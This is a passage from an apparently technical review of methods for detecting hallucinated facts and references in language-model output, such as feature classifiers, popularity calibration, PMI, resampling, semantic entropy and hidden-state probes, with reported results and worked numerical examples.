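Naser's classifier labels references as real or hallucinated without looking them up. A program reduces each reference to 27 features of its text, such as the length of the title, the number of authors, the age of the paper and the format of its identifier. A set of decision trees learns which combinations of features are associated with the references that the audit labelled as hallucinated. Naser repeatedly trained the classifier on four-fifths of the 69,557 references and tested it on the rest. It reached an AUROC of 0.876 and classified 79% of references correctly, compared with the 58% that would have been correct if every reference had been labelled real.

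No single feature does much alone. These are the five best:

| Feature | Real references | "Hallucinated" references | AUROC of this feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 11.7 years | 10.5 years | 0.619 |
| Average length of the author list | 28.6 characters | 21.3 characters | 0.601 |
| Variety of the authors' initials | 3.35 | 2.51 | 0.595 |
| Contains "et al." | 22% | 5% | 0.584 |
| Average number of authors | 2.07 | 1.81 | 0.580 |

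A simpler classifier that only adds up the features scored 0.726, so much of the performance comes from combinations of them.

Four of the top five features describe how fully a reference lists its authors, and the other is the reference's age. None measures how common a name, title or journal is. Some lower-ranked features come closer to measuring typicality, including flags for round years, generic journal names and titles that follow a template. The classifier is therefore better evidence that models shorten author lists than that they fall back on common values.

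The classifier may also be worse at detecting fabrication than its AUROC suggests. Most of the references the audit labelled as hallucinated are probably to real papers, so the classifier may often pick out garbled references instead of invented ones. The data may also include papers that models chose from supplied lists, and the classifier could then gain accuracy just by separating copied references from recalled ones.

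Repetition could also raise the score, because models cite famous papers repeatedly and copies of one reference could end up in both the training data and the test data. The lengths of a reference's title, author list and journal name together nearly identify it, so the decision trees could learn to recognize famous papers. Naser left out the number of models that gave each reference, to avoid circularity, but does not describe keeping copies of a reference in the same dataset.

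In a harder test, the classifier was trained on nine models and applied to the tenth. Its AUROC averaged 0.834 and ranged from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini. So some of the signs carry over to new models, though much better to some than to others. This test doesn't fully solve the problem of repeated references either, because different models often cite the same famous papers.

### Adding popularity to a model's confidence

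Ni and colleagues measured typicality more directly, using the popularity of an answer to correct a model's confidence in it. For each combination of model and question type, they trained a small neural network to predict whether the model's answer was right. Its inputs were the model's confidence and up to three measures of popularity: how well known the question's subject is, how well known the answer is, and how many Wikipedia articles mention both. They used half of the questions for training and half for testing. Where a model got fewer than 25% or more than 75% of answers right, they discarded enough of the more common kind to leave equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

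With all three measures, the network cut the average confidence in wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254 and the calibration error from 0.356 to 0.050. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy at that level of confidence.

Neither improvement shows that the network can distinguish wrong answers from right ones. If half of the answers in a test are right, a program that gives every answer a confidence of 50% has almost no calibration error. It also lowers the confidence in wrong answers to 50%, even though it treats all answers the same. To separate the two effects, the team trained the same kind of network on confidence alone.

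| Method | Calibration error | AUROC | Answers correctly classified as right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | 0.356 | 0.839 | 77.1% |
| Network trained on confidence alone | 0.052 | 0.840 | 77.1% |
| Network trained on confidence and shared articles | 0.050 | 0.877 | 82.6% |

Nearly all of the improvement in calibration therefore comes from rescaling confidence that was too high. A standard statistical correction that uses no popularity data had an even lower calibration error, 0.038, and lowered the confidence in wrong answers to 0.305. Popularity does modestly improve the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, adding about four correct rankings in every 100 pairs. The gain was about the same when the team kept the original mix of right and wrong answers.

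The kind of popularity matters a great deal. The next table shows the share of answers that each method classified correctly.

| | Film directors | Song performers | Birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 81.9% | 80.7% | 68.7% |
| Confidence and the answer's own popularity | 82.7% | 81.9% | 71.6% |
| Confidence and shared articles | 89.5% | 88.4% | 69.9% |

Of these measures, the popularity of the answer itself is the closest to typicality. It helped most with birthplaces, where wrong answers skew most strongly toward popular cities, but even there it added only about three percentage points.

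The number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the director and the film is closer to a fact-check, because a director who shares many articles with a film probably worked on it. For the five open models, the median number of shared articles was zero or one for wrong directors and 11 to 24 for right ones. When the models estimated all three kinds of popularity without any lookup, the share of answers classified correctly rose only from 77.1% to 79.0%.

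The relationship between popularity and error can also reverse from one model to another. ChatGPT's wrong birthplaces were more popular than its right ones, unlike those of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. A fixed rule that treats popular cities as suspicious might therefore help detect ChatGPT's errors but make detection worse for the other two models.

The correction based on shared articles generalized better. It raised the AUROC from 0.830 to 0.861 on an unseen model. On a new type of question, it raised the AUROC from 0.828 to 0.845 but slightly increased the calibration error.

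### Comparing an answer with the model's prior

Another method uses the model's probabilities to look for default answers. If an answer is just as likely without the question as with it, the question probably had little influence on the answer.

In *Controlled Hallucinations*, Filippova (2020) used an early version of this idea to find unsupported words in training data. The data paired tables of facts about people with sentences from their biographies. One network learned to write the sentences from the tables, and a second learned from the sentences alone. If a table gives a birth month, the first network should put most of its probability on that month, while the second spreads it over all twelve. But if a sentence calls someone French and the table doesn't, the second network may give "French" a higher probability than the first does.

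A sentence's score was the share of its words that the first network failed to predict and that had a higher probability under the second. Filippova labelled each training sentence with one of five levels of this score, trained a new network on the labelled data, and used it to generate sentences at the lowest-scoring level. Human raters found 66% of these sentences faithful to the table, compared with 51% without the labels. Labels based on how many words the sentence shared with the table raised the figure to 76%.

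Later methods run a single language model twice. The resulting score is called pointwise mutual information, or PMI, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites a 2019 paper by Takayama and Arase for it. The first run gives the probability of each token of the answer after the question. The second gives the probability of the same tokens without the question. The score is the average difference between their logarithms:

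PMI = (1/T) Σ [log p(y_t | x, y_<t) − log p(y_t | y_<t)]

Here x is the question, y_t is the t-th token of the answer, y_<t are the tokens before it, and T is the number of tokens in the answer. If a one-token answer has a probability of 30% with the question and 2% without it, the score is the natural logarithm of 15, or about 2.7. If the probability is 30% with or without the question, the score is 0, and a detector treats the answer as suspect.

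The method has done badly in recent tests. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 ways of scoring uncertainty on three older open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On short factual questions, PMI had an average AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The average log-probability of the tokens, which is the same formula without subtracting the prior, scored 0.64, so the subtraction removed useful information. The probability of the whole answer scored 0.71.

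The subtraction can make a more likely answer look more suspicious. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives city A a probability of 30% for one botanist, the same as for any other botanist. For a second botanist, it gives a small town a probability of 5%, compared with the usual 1%. After the subtraction, city A scores 0 and the town scores about 1.6, so city A looks more suspicious even though it is six times as likely to be right. The score measures how much the question changed the model's answer, not whether the answer is true.

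Removing the whole question also gives a poor estimate of the prior, because nothing then prompts the model to give a year. If the model dated a lichen survey to 1987, that answer would seem to depend heavily on the question even if the model gave 1987 for every island. Answers that repeat words from the question may score well for the same reason.

A variant called conditional PMI did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.31, so it usually rated right answers as more suspect than wrong ones. This may be because its formula can make an answer look safer when the model is uncertain, which is a simpler explanation than common answers being more often true. The variant applies the correction only to tokens with high uncertainty, and multiplies it by 3.6. If such a token has a probability of 30% with the question and 1% without it, the correction subtracts 16.6 from an uncertainty of 1.2.

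An earlier paper, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024), covers summaries and translations, for which the model has the source text. It measured how much output quality improves when a program discards the most uncertain texts. A score of 0 means the method does no better than discarding texts at random, and 1 is perfect. For Stable LM 2 12B, PMI averaged 0.08 and the average log-probability averaged 0.17. PMI was slightly better on news summaries but much worse on translations.

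Agnimo and colleagues also tested methods that learn from 1,000 examples what a model's internal activity normally looks like, then treat responses with unusual activity as suspect. On short factual questions, three of these methods had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.51, which is close to chance, so treating typical responses as suspect would have worked no better. The researchers suggest that false answers need not look unusual, because the same model produces both true and false answers.

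On a task that required models to stick to supplied documents, the same three methods scored between 0.27 and 0.32. Longer responses contained more errors on this task, and length alone scored 0.69. Reversing the methods, so that typical responses count as more suspect, would raise their scores to about 0.7, but length may explain that result.

### Swapping the subject of the question

Asking the same question about other subjects would give a better estimate of the prior. If a model answered that an island's first lichen survey was in 1987, someone could ask it for the year of the first survey on 20 other islands. If most of those answers were also 1987, the original answer would depend little on which island was named.

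This test could expose some defaults that look harmless in a single answer, such as the mining output of "50" that a model gave for most Chinese cities. Birthplaces are harder to test because many players were born in the same few cities, so the tester has to compare how often the model repeats an answer with how often the true answers repeat.

The result also depends on which substitutes are chosen. If a model has a default name for Scottish botanists, asking about other Scottish islands may reveal that default. Asking about islands off Chile may produce a different default, and the Scottish name would then wrongly seem specific to the original question.

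Luo, Xiao and Ma (2023), in *Zero-Resource Hallucination Prevention for Large Language Models*, tested a version that hides the subject instead of replacing it. They had a model explain a concept, such as a medicine or a legal term, then masked the concept in the prompt and measured how much the explanation's probabilities changed. A small change suggested that the model would have given much the same explanation for anything. Across four models, the AUROC for identifying questions about unfamiliar concepts ranged from 0.53 to 0.72.

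The paper's main method works in the opposite direction and had more success. It masks the concept's name in the explanation and measures how easily the model can recover the name from the remaining text. An explanation consisting of defaults would fit many medicines, so the name should be hard to recover. The method scored between 0.918 and 0.927 on all four models.

Part of that success may come from the names. Of the 180 test concepts, 74 were fictional, and a model is likely to give an invented name a low probability after any explanation, good or bad. The score does not correct for how probable the name was before the explanation. The test also labelled concepts as familiar or unfamiliar, not individual details as true or false, so a model could pass the test on a well-known medicine and still invent the year it was approved.

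*Counterfactual Probing for Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2025) changes a finished statement instead of the question. For example, it changes the end of the Second World War from 1945 to 1944, or replaces Einstein with Newton as the developer of relativity. This can show how strongly a model favors one value over another, but a model would also strongly favor a value that it often gives by default. Asking about a different subject is a more direct test for defaults, though there is little recent evidence on how well it works for invented names and dates.

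### How many flags are right

When fabrications are rare, most of the references that even a fairly good detector flags are real. Suppose a detector catches 80% of false references and flags 20% of real ones. These figures are illustrative, not results from Naser's classifier, and would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.88 if the scores of real and false references followed bell curves of equal width.

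At the rate of about 0.4% that Zhao and colleagues give for false references in recent arXiv papers, 10,000 references would include 40 false ones. The detector would flag 32 of them, along with 1,992 of the 9,960 real ones, so only about 1.6% of the references it flagged would be false.

The same detector would be much more useful on unchecked output from a model:

| Source of the references | Share that are false | Share of flags that are right | Share of unflagged references that are false |
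|---|---|---|---|
| Recent arXiv papers | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Naser's ten models, counting probable matches as real | 17% | 45% | 5% |
| Xu and colleagues' 13 models | 50% | 80% | 20% |

A detector that catches 80% of false references in arXiv papers would have to flag no more than about 0.3% of real ones for half of its flags to be right.

Flags can still help people decide what to check first. Checking the 2,024 flagged arXiv references would uncover 32 fabrications, while checking the same number at random would uncover about eight. Naser estimates that screening could reduce database searches by 40% to 60%. But those searches took a median of 1.2 seconds per reference, so checking a paper with 50 references would take about a minute. Screening makes more sense for details that take a person longer to verify, such as quotations and statistics, though a detector for those would need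 different features.

Flags also become more informative when many occur in one document. With the same illustrative detector, a paper with 30 real references would get six flags on average, and more than 11 only about 1% of the time. The cancer paper that Topaz described, in which 18 of 30 references were fabricated, would get about 17. A paper with a single fabricated reference would get 6.6 on average, too close to six to stand out. The 1% figure assumes that flags are independent, but a journal's citation style can affect every reference in a paper at once.

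For a large collection, the share of flagged references also gives an estimate of the share that are false:

share false = (share flagged − 0.2) ÷ (0.8 − 0.2)

Like Zhao and colleagues' method, this can measure fabrication without identifying which references are false. But it requires a very accurate estimate of the detector's false-alarm rate. If the estimate is 20% but the detector flags 21% of real references, a collection with 0.4% false references will seem to have 2.1%.

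### When a model's defaults change

A detector that learns one model's patterns can fail when the next version has different ones. In Naser's test on unseen models, the AUROC was 0.893 for Claude Haiku 3.5 but 0.739 for Haiku 4.5. Lists of the names models produce most often also go out of date as new versions appear. A user could also remove several of the classifier's best clues by asking for complete author lists.

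Changing the task can affect which uncertainty scores work best more than changing the model does. Agnimo and colleagues ranked their uncertainty scores by performance on each task and compared the rankings, using a measure on which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Average agreement was 0.09 to 0.13 between tasks for a given model, and 0.66 between models answering the same short factual questions. A method that works well on birthplaces therefore needs a new test before anyone uses it on references or statistics.

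Real details can change as well. If journals began to print shorter author lists, the illustrative detector might flag 30% of real references instead of 20%. That would add nearly 1,000 false alarms for every 10,000 references, even if models invented no more references than before.

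## Resampling and entropy: detecting fabrication by disagreement

Someone who doubts a model's answer can ask the same question several more times and compare the results. If the model has learned the capital of France, it will name Paris every time, but otherwise it may name Naples, then Rome, then Berlin (an example from *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024). This check doesn't need a database of facts or a list of typical values, but it fails when the model makes the same wrong guess every time.

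Resampling compares an answer only with the model's other answers to the same question. A value that is typical of those answers is more likely to be true.

### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced the best-known early version, SelfCheckGPT, in 2023. It collects several new answers to the original prompt, compares each sentence of the first answer with all of them, and treats disagreement as a sign of fabrication. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), the method is based on the intuition that a model is more consistent when it has the relevant knowledge.

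*BEACON* (2026) lists three ways to measure the agreement. The first counts shared words, and the second, BERTScore, compares numerical representations of the words' meanings. In the third, a smaller language model estimates the probability that one text contradicts another. Suppose the first answer dates the lichen survey to 1987, and the smaller model estimates the probabilities that five new answers contradict that sentence as 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.72, so the date looks doubtful.

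*SelfCheck-Eval* includes a more elaborate way of counting words. It estimates the probability of each word t as

p(t) = (count of t + 1) ÷ (total words + number of different words)

and treats improbable words as suspect. Take five answers of ten words each, including the one under examination, that are identical except for the year. If every answer has a different year, there are 14 different words, and 1987 has a probability of 2/64, or about 3%. If all five give 1987, its probability is 6/60, or 10%. The method then adds the probabilities of words with very similar meanings. This helps with synonyms, but it could also make 1987 and 1988 count as agreement if their numerical representations are close enough.

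### How to calculate semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues calculate semantic entropy, the spread of a model's answers over different meanings, as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the question. They used ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which means that if either one is true, the other must be too. A language model judges this with the question in view, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer.
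3. Estimate the probability of each group by adding up the probabilities of its answers, then rescale so that the groups sum to one. The researchers average the log-probability over the tokens of each answer, because long sentences would otherwise seem less probable than short ones.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups.

For a question x and groups of answers c, the formula is

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

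Many commercial models do not provide the probabilities of their answers. For these models, the share of answers in each group can replace P(c | x), and Farquhar and colleagues found that this simpler version performs about as well.

Suppose ten answers about the lichen survey give 1987 four times, 1991 three times, 1979 twice and 1983 once. The entropy is

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 1.28

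Entropy is measured in nats here because the formula uses natural logarithms. With ten samples it ranges from 0, when all the answers are identical, to ln 10, or 2.30, when they are all different. The prior over the botanists' 52 possible birthplaces has an entropy of 2.99 nats, so ten samples will always underestimate it. At a temperature of 0.5 the same prior has an entropy of only 0.90 nats, although the model has no more information about the botanist. Scores from different temperatures are therefore not comparable.

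Semantic entropy is calculated for a question, so every answer to that question gets the same score. In the example, 1987 and 1983 both get 1.28, although the model gave 1987 four times and 1983 only once. SelfCheckGPT would rate 1983 as more suspect.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts semantic entropy to single claims. The method takes 25 new responses, sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy of these three groups. If all 25 responses contradict the claim, they form one group and the entropy is 0, the same as if all 25 support it. Checking which group is the largest distinguishes the two cases.

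### What the 2024 study found

In a *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six older models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The questions came from five datasets: trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), the life sciences (BioASQ), real Google searches (NQ-Open) and arithmetic word problems (SVAMP). Some datasets supply a passage containing the answer, but the researchers left the passages out so the models had to rely on memory.

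Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy over exact wordings scored 0.691, asking the model whether its own answer was true after showing it several alternatives scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity scored 0.687. The wrong answers included consistent errors, which semantic entropy cannot detect, so its score probably understates how well it catches answers that vary.

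An AUROC of 0.79 still leaves many false alarms. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 80% of the wrong answers would also flag about 38% of the right ones. If one answer in ten were wrong, only about one flagged answer in five would be wrong.

Longer texts need extra steps, because two biographies of one person can differ by covering different parts of their life. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. A program split these into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim might answer, then answered each question three times. The researchers calculated the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the six questions. If more than half of GPT-4's answers to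 a question were that the information was unavailable or unknown, they treated the uncertainty as maximal.

This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But checking 150 claims required 2,700 new answers, or about 130 per biography. The main source of error was questions that missed the point of the claim.

The new answers also depended partly on the old text, because the prompt included the biography up to that point. If an account of the lichen survey has already named Margaret Ellis, the model generates every new answer about the number of species with that name in the prompt. A fabricated name early in a text could therefore make later fabrications look more consistent than they would without it.

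### Weaker results on newer models

Later tests have been less favourable. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 detectors in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of 17 datasets, and gave the same five sampled answers to every method that needed them. The table shows average AUROCs on question answering.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
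| SelfCheckGPT, using contradictions | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Token probabilities of the original answer | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| Classifier trained on internal activity | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

Token probabilities from the original answer worked better than either resampling method on all four models, and they don't require generating new answers. BEACON's tests gave similarly low scores for resampling, 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.579 for approximations of SelfCheckGPT. In its best run, BEACON reached 0.825 by combining 31 signals, including semantic entropy.

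The drop from 0.79 to about 0.6 doesn't show that newer models are harder to check, because Li and colleagues used half as many samples and included in their average multiple-choice questions and questions about a supplied passage, where a model does not have to recall a fact. On TriviaQA, which is closer to the problem of missing facts, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.845 with Llama 3.2 3B and token probabilities scored 0.831, a difference small enough to be chance. With the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, token probabilities scored 0.788 on TriviaQA, SelfCheckGPT 0.720 and semantic entropy 0.702.

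The lowest AUROCs in the benchmark may also be inflated. Li and colleagues used the test data to decide whether a high or a low detector score should count as suspicious, and none of their reported AUROCs is below 0.5. A detector that was usually wrong could therefore be reported as better than chance.

All of these models have open weights, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. The results may not hold for the strongest commercial models, which Li and colleagues did not test.

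### What resampling costs

Li and colleagues also measured running times for Llama 3.2 3B on four datasets. Semantic entropy took 444 seconds per 100 questions on one data-centre GPU, compared with 4.5 seconds for token probabilities. Of the 444 seconds, about 7 went on grouping the answers and computing the entropy, and nearly all the rest went on generating five extra answers to each question. These timings are rough. The same table gives 5.1 seconds for another method that needs five extra answers, so Li and colleagues may not have counted sampling time in the same way for every method.

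Kossen and colleagues tried to avoid this extra computation by estimating semantic entropy from a single answer. They sampled ten answers to each training question and labelled the question's entropy as high or low. They then trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the model's hidden state, the numbers inside the model at one point in its processing. Training doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because the label depends only on how much the model's answers vary. The trained probe can estimate the entropy of a new question from one answer or, slightly less accurately, before the model has written anything.

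To test whether the probe responds to uncertainty, the team gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's estimates fell too. On one dataset, however, the probe may partly have been detecting yes-or-no questions, which have low entropy because they allow few answers.

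The entropy probes detected errors less well than full resampling did, but they generalized better than probes trained directly on right and wrong answers. When both kinds were trained on some datasets and tested on another, the entropy probes' AUROCs were 2 to 11 points higher, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

Probes trained on right and wrong answers seem to work better than entropy probes when the training and test questions come from the same dataset. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) tested three newer models on four datasets. Entropy probes scored between 0.73 and 0.87, while a probe trained on right and wrong answers scored between 0.77 and 0.93 and did better in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The paper's own detector also reads hidden states and can check several thousand answers per second.

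In Li and colleagues' benchmark, a probe trained to predict semantic entropy scored 0.810 on question answering with Llama 3.1 8B, higher than the 0.625 for semantic entropy itself. Five samples give a noisy measure of entropy for any one question, and a probe trained on many questions may average out some of that noise. Preparing and running the probe took 453 seconds per 100 questions, because the training examples still needed resampling. The trained probe saves time only when someone uses it on many more questions.

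Probes also require access to a model's hidden states, which users of commercial chatbots do not normally have. Those users can still repeat a question and compare the answers.

### References that come back

References are especially easy to check by repetition, because a program can compare titles without judging whole sentences. Naser gave ten models each request three times and checked whether references that recurred were more likely to be real. Naser also looked at titles that several models gave for the same request.

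| How often the reference appeared | Share that matched a real work |
|---|---|
| In one of three runs of a model | 28.6% |
| In two or three runs | 88.9% |
| From one model only | 16.5% |
| From two models | 87.4% |

Naser gives two figures for three models, 95.6% and 91.8%. The 95.6% is for titles that three or more models gave. The 91.8% could be for titles that exactly three gave, since Naser lists it alongside 92.1% for four and 97% for five or more. The two figures would then be compatible if about 70% of the titles from three or more models came from at least five. But Naser also describes the filter behind the 91.8% as requiring at least three models, in which case the figures contradict each other.

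Whichever is right, a reference that recurs is much more likely to be real than one that doesn't. The size of the difference is less certain, for two reasons. If the counts include the task with a supplied list of papers, some real papers recurred because several models copied them from that list. The comparison between models also counts distinct titles, so a garbled title of a real paper may match neither another model's version nor the database.

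Agreement between models is weaker evidence that a reference is real when the models are closely related. Naser measured how many titles two models had in common, as a share of all the titles either produced. For most pairs this overlap was between 0.15 and 0.25, but for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano it was 0.54. Models from the same company probably share training data, so they could also share mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 overlapped least with the others, at 0.09 to 0.13, so a filter based on agreement would discard more of its references, including real ones.

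Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in a set of models that included larger commercial ones. For each model and request, they calculated a stability score:

stability = 1 − (number of different titles ÷ total number of titles)

A score of 0 means no title recurred, and 0.5 means each title appeared twice on average. Xu and colleagues describe 1 as perfect consistency, but no model could reach it in their test. A model that returned the same 30 references in all four runs would score 0.75, and one that returned the same 10 in all twelve runs would score 0.92.

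| Model | Real references | Invalid references |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.577 | 0.226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.571 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.512 | 0.040 |
| Phi-4 | 0.191 | 0.007 |
| Average of all 13 models | 0.43 | 0.09 |

Real references were more stable than invalid ones in all 13 models. GPT-5 almost never repeated an invalid title, while each of its real titles appeared about twice on average. However, a single cut-off would not work for every model, because Phi-4's real references were less stable than DeepSeek's invalid ones.

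The four models with the fewest invalid references also repeated them the most, with stability scores between 0.175 and 0.226. More accurate models may make fewer random errors, so that the errors that remain are more persistent. If so, repetition would become less useful for detecting fabrication as models improve. Alternatively, some of these "invalid" references may be real works that the databases list poorly. Such works would make up a larger share of the invalid references from a model that fabricates few, and they would recur as other real works do.

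Asking a model directly whether a reference exists may not be a good substitute for repetition. Xu and colleagues showed the 13 models 50 real references and 50 invalid ones from published papers, with web search switched on. On average, the models judged 38% of them correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing.

### What the filters throw away

A repetition filter removes real references along with false ones. Naser reports how many of the recurring references are real, but not how many real references the filter discards. That depends on how many references recur at all:

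| Of 1,000 references | Real ones kept | False ones kept | Real ones discarded | Share of real ones discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 recur | 445 | 55 | 143 | 24% |
| 200 recur | 178 | 22 | 229 | 56% |

The recurrence counts are hypothetical, and the other columns follow from Naser's rates of 88.9% and 28.6%. The same filter could remove a quarter of the real works or more than half of them.

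The losses would fall mainly on obscure works. Suppose a model names a famous paper in 90% of runs and a little-known one in 30%. If each appears at least once in three runs, the famous paper has a 97% chance of having appeared at least twice, and the little-known one has a 33% chance. The filter measures how readily a model produces a title, which depends on the paper's fame as well as on whether it exists.

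Xu and colleagues' results fit this. The references repeated most often include some of the best-known papers in computer science. One on NeRF, a method for creating three-dimensional scenes from photographs, made up 6.5% of all valid references in computer graphics. But some other frequently repeated papers were far from classics, such as one on tracking the attention of mobile-phone users. Each prompt named an example paper from the field, and the models may have repeated it, so recurrence can come from the prompt as well as from what a model has learned.

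Models already favour highly cited papers when they give real references, and a repetition filter would strengthen that preference. This would most hurt people researching narrow subjects. If a model cited Ishbel Gillies's newsletter article on lichens in only one run out of three, the filter would discard the one source that gives the right year. It makes more sense to treat a reference that appears once as unchecked than as false, since more than a quarter of those in Naser's study were real. Looking up the title also takes less work than running the whole request three times.

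### Variation that has nothing to do with ignorance

Answers can differ even when the model has learned the fact. Grouping answers by meaning handles most differences in wording, but it can fail when answers differ in detail. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Of three sampled answers, one said 1998 and two said 1 October 1998. The method put the year and the exact date in separate groups because the year does not entail the date. The entropy was therefore 0.64 nats, even though all three answers were correct.

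For the biographies, the researchers used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule would group 1998 with 1 October 1998, but it could also hide real disagreement. If a program compares each new answer only with the first one in a group, then 1 October 1998 and 3 March 1998 could both join a group that starts with 1998, although they contradict each other.

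Semantic entropy can also mislead when a question has several right answers. A model asked to name a lichen that grows in Scotland could give ten species in ten runs and be right every time, but the entropy of its answers would be as high as if it had invented them all. Statisticians call uncertainty from a lack of information epistemic, and variation that belongs to the question itself aleatoric. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not separate the two.

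Low entropy doesn't show that a question has only one correct answer, because a model can have a strong default. When a model nearly always outputs California when asked for a US state, the entropy is low even though 50 answers are correct.

Requests for references are an extreme case, since thousands of papers may suit a broad topic. Two lists with no title in common could both be real. Naser's filters partly avoid this problem by counting how often each title recurs instead of measuring how much whole lists vary, but a real paper can still fail to recur because many others also suit the topic.

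A narrower question removes much of this harmless variation. Kossen and colleagues mention earlier methods that look for inconsistencies by asking follow-up questions about the original answer. To check a reference, someone could give the model the title and ask several times who wrote the paper. That question has one right answer, so disagreement is more informative, but it would not prove that the paper is invented, because the model could be getting the coauthors of a real paper wrong.

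## Errors that repeat on every sample, and what can still detect them

If a model wrongly dates the lichen survey to 1987 in every sample, resampling makes that year look reliable. This is a self-consistent error, meaning a wrong answer that keeps the same meaning in every sample. Other signals catch some of these errors, but they work less well on them than on errors that vary from sample to sample.

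### Why larger models do not remove these errors

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for self-consistent errors in answers to trivia questions (TriviaQA) and science questions (SciQ). When a model got a question wrong at temperature 0, they drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They counted the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning.

A model can pass this test without being certain, because a temperature of 0.5 makes its most likely answer even more likely. Suppose a model has two possible one-token answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 82%. At a temperature of 1, all 15 samples would be wrong only about 5% of the time. At 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 95%, and all 15 samples would be wrong about half of the time.

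The team counted errors in nine open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Suppose a small model makes 300 varying errors and 50 self-consistent ones per 1,000 questions, while a larger model makes 100 and 50. The share of errors that resampling cannot detect then rises from 14% to 33%.

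These totals don't show whether the same questions stay wrong. A larger model might correct some repeated errors but give the same wrong answer every time to questions on which a smaller model's answers varied. Mistakes in the answer key could also add to the count, since a right answer that the key marks as wrong would repeat on every sample regardless of model size.

To compare detectors, the team built two test sets for each model and dataset, one with only self-consistent errors and one with only varying errors. Both sets had the same number of errors and the same number of right answers. In the table, the middle columns give AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, and the last column gives the range over four models and both datasets.

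| Method | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors | Self-consistent errors, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.75–0.86 |

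Semantic entropy was bound to fail on these errors, because the team selected them for not varying. Its score can even fall below 0.5, since some correct answers do vary and so look more suspect than the errors. The other results are more informative, because those methods don't compare repeated answers and still all did worse on self-consistent errors.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found a similar pattern when they changed the prompt instead of resampling. They gave 16 older open models multiple-choice questions and shuffled the options or the worked examples, or paraphrased the question. They tested whether four detection scores differed between right and wrong answers, and between answers that changed with the prompt and answers that didn't. On three benchmarks, the scores differed significantly between changed and unchanged answers in 11 of 12 tests,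 but between right and wrong answers in only 6 of 12.

On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, most errors persisted across prompts, and none of the four scores differed significantly between right and wrong answers. But these tests compare averages over 16 models, so they don't measure how well a score would separate individual right answers from wrong ones.

### Tuned models that hardly vary

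On some questions, a tuned model gives nearly the same answer every time. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions at a temperature of 1 and grouped similar answers. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so its AUROC on them is 0.500, no better than chance. Token entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about each next token, had an AUROC of 0.603 on the same questions.

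The 40% includes questions that the model got right every time, so it is not a rate of self-consistent errors. In one of Liu's examples, the model answered all ten times that eaten watermelon seeds pass through the body harmlessly.

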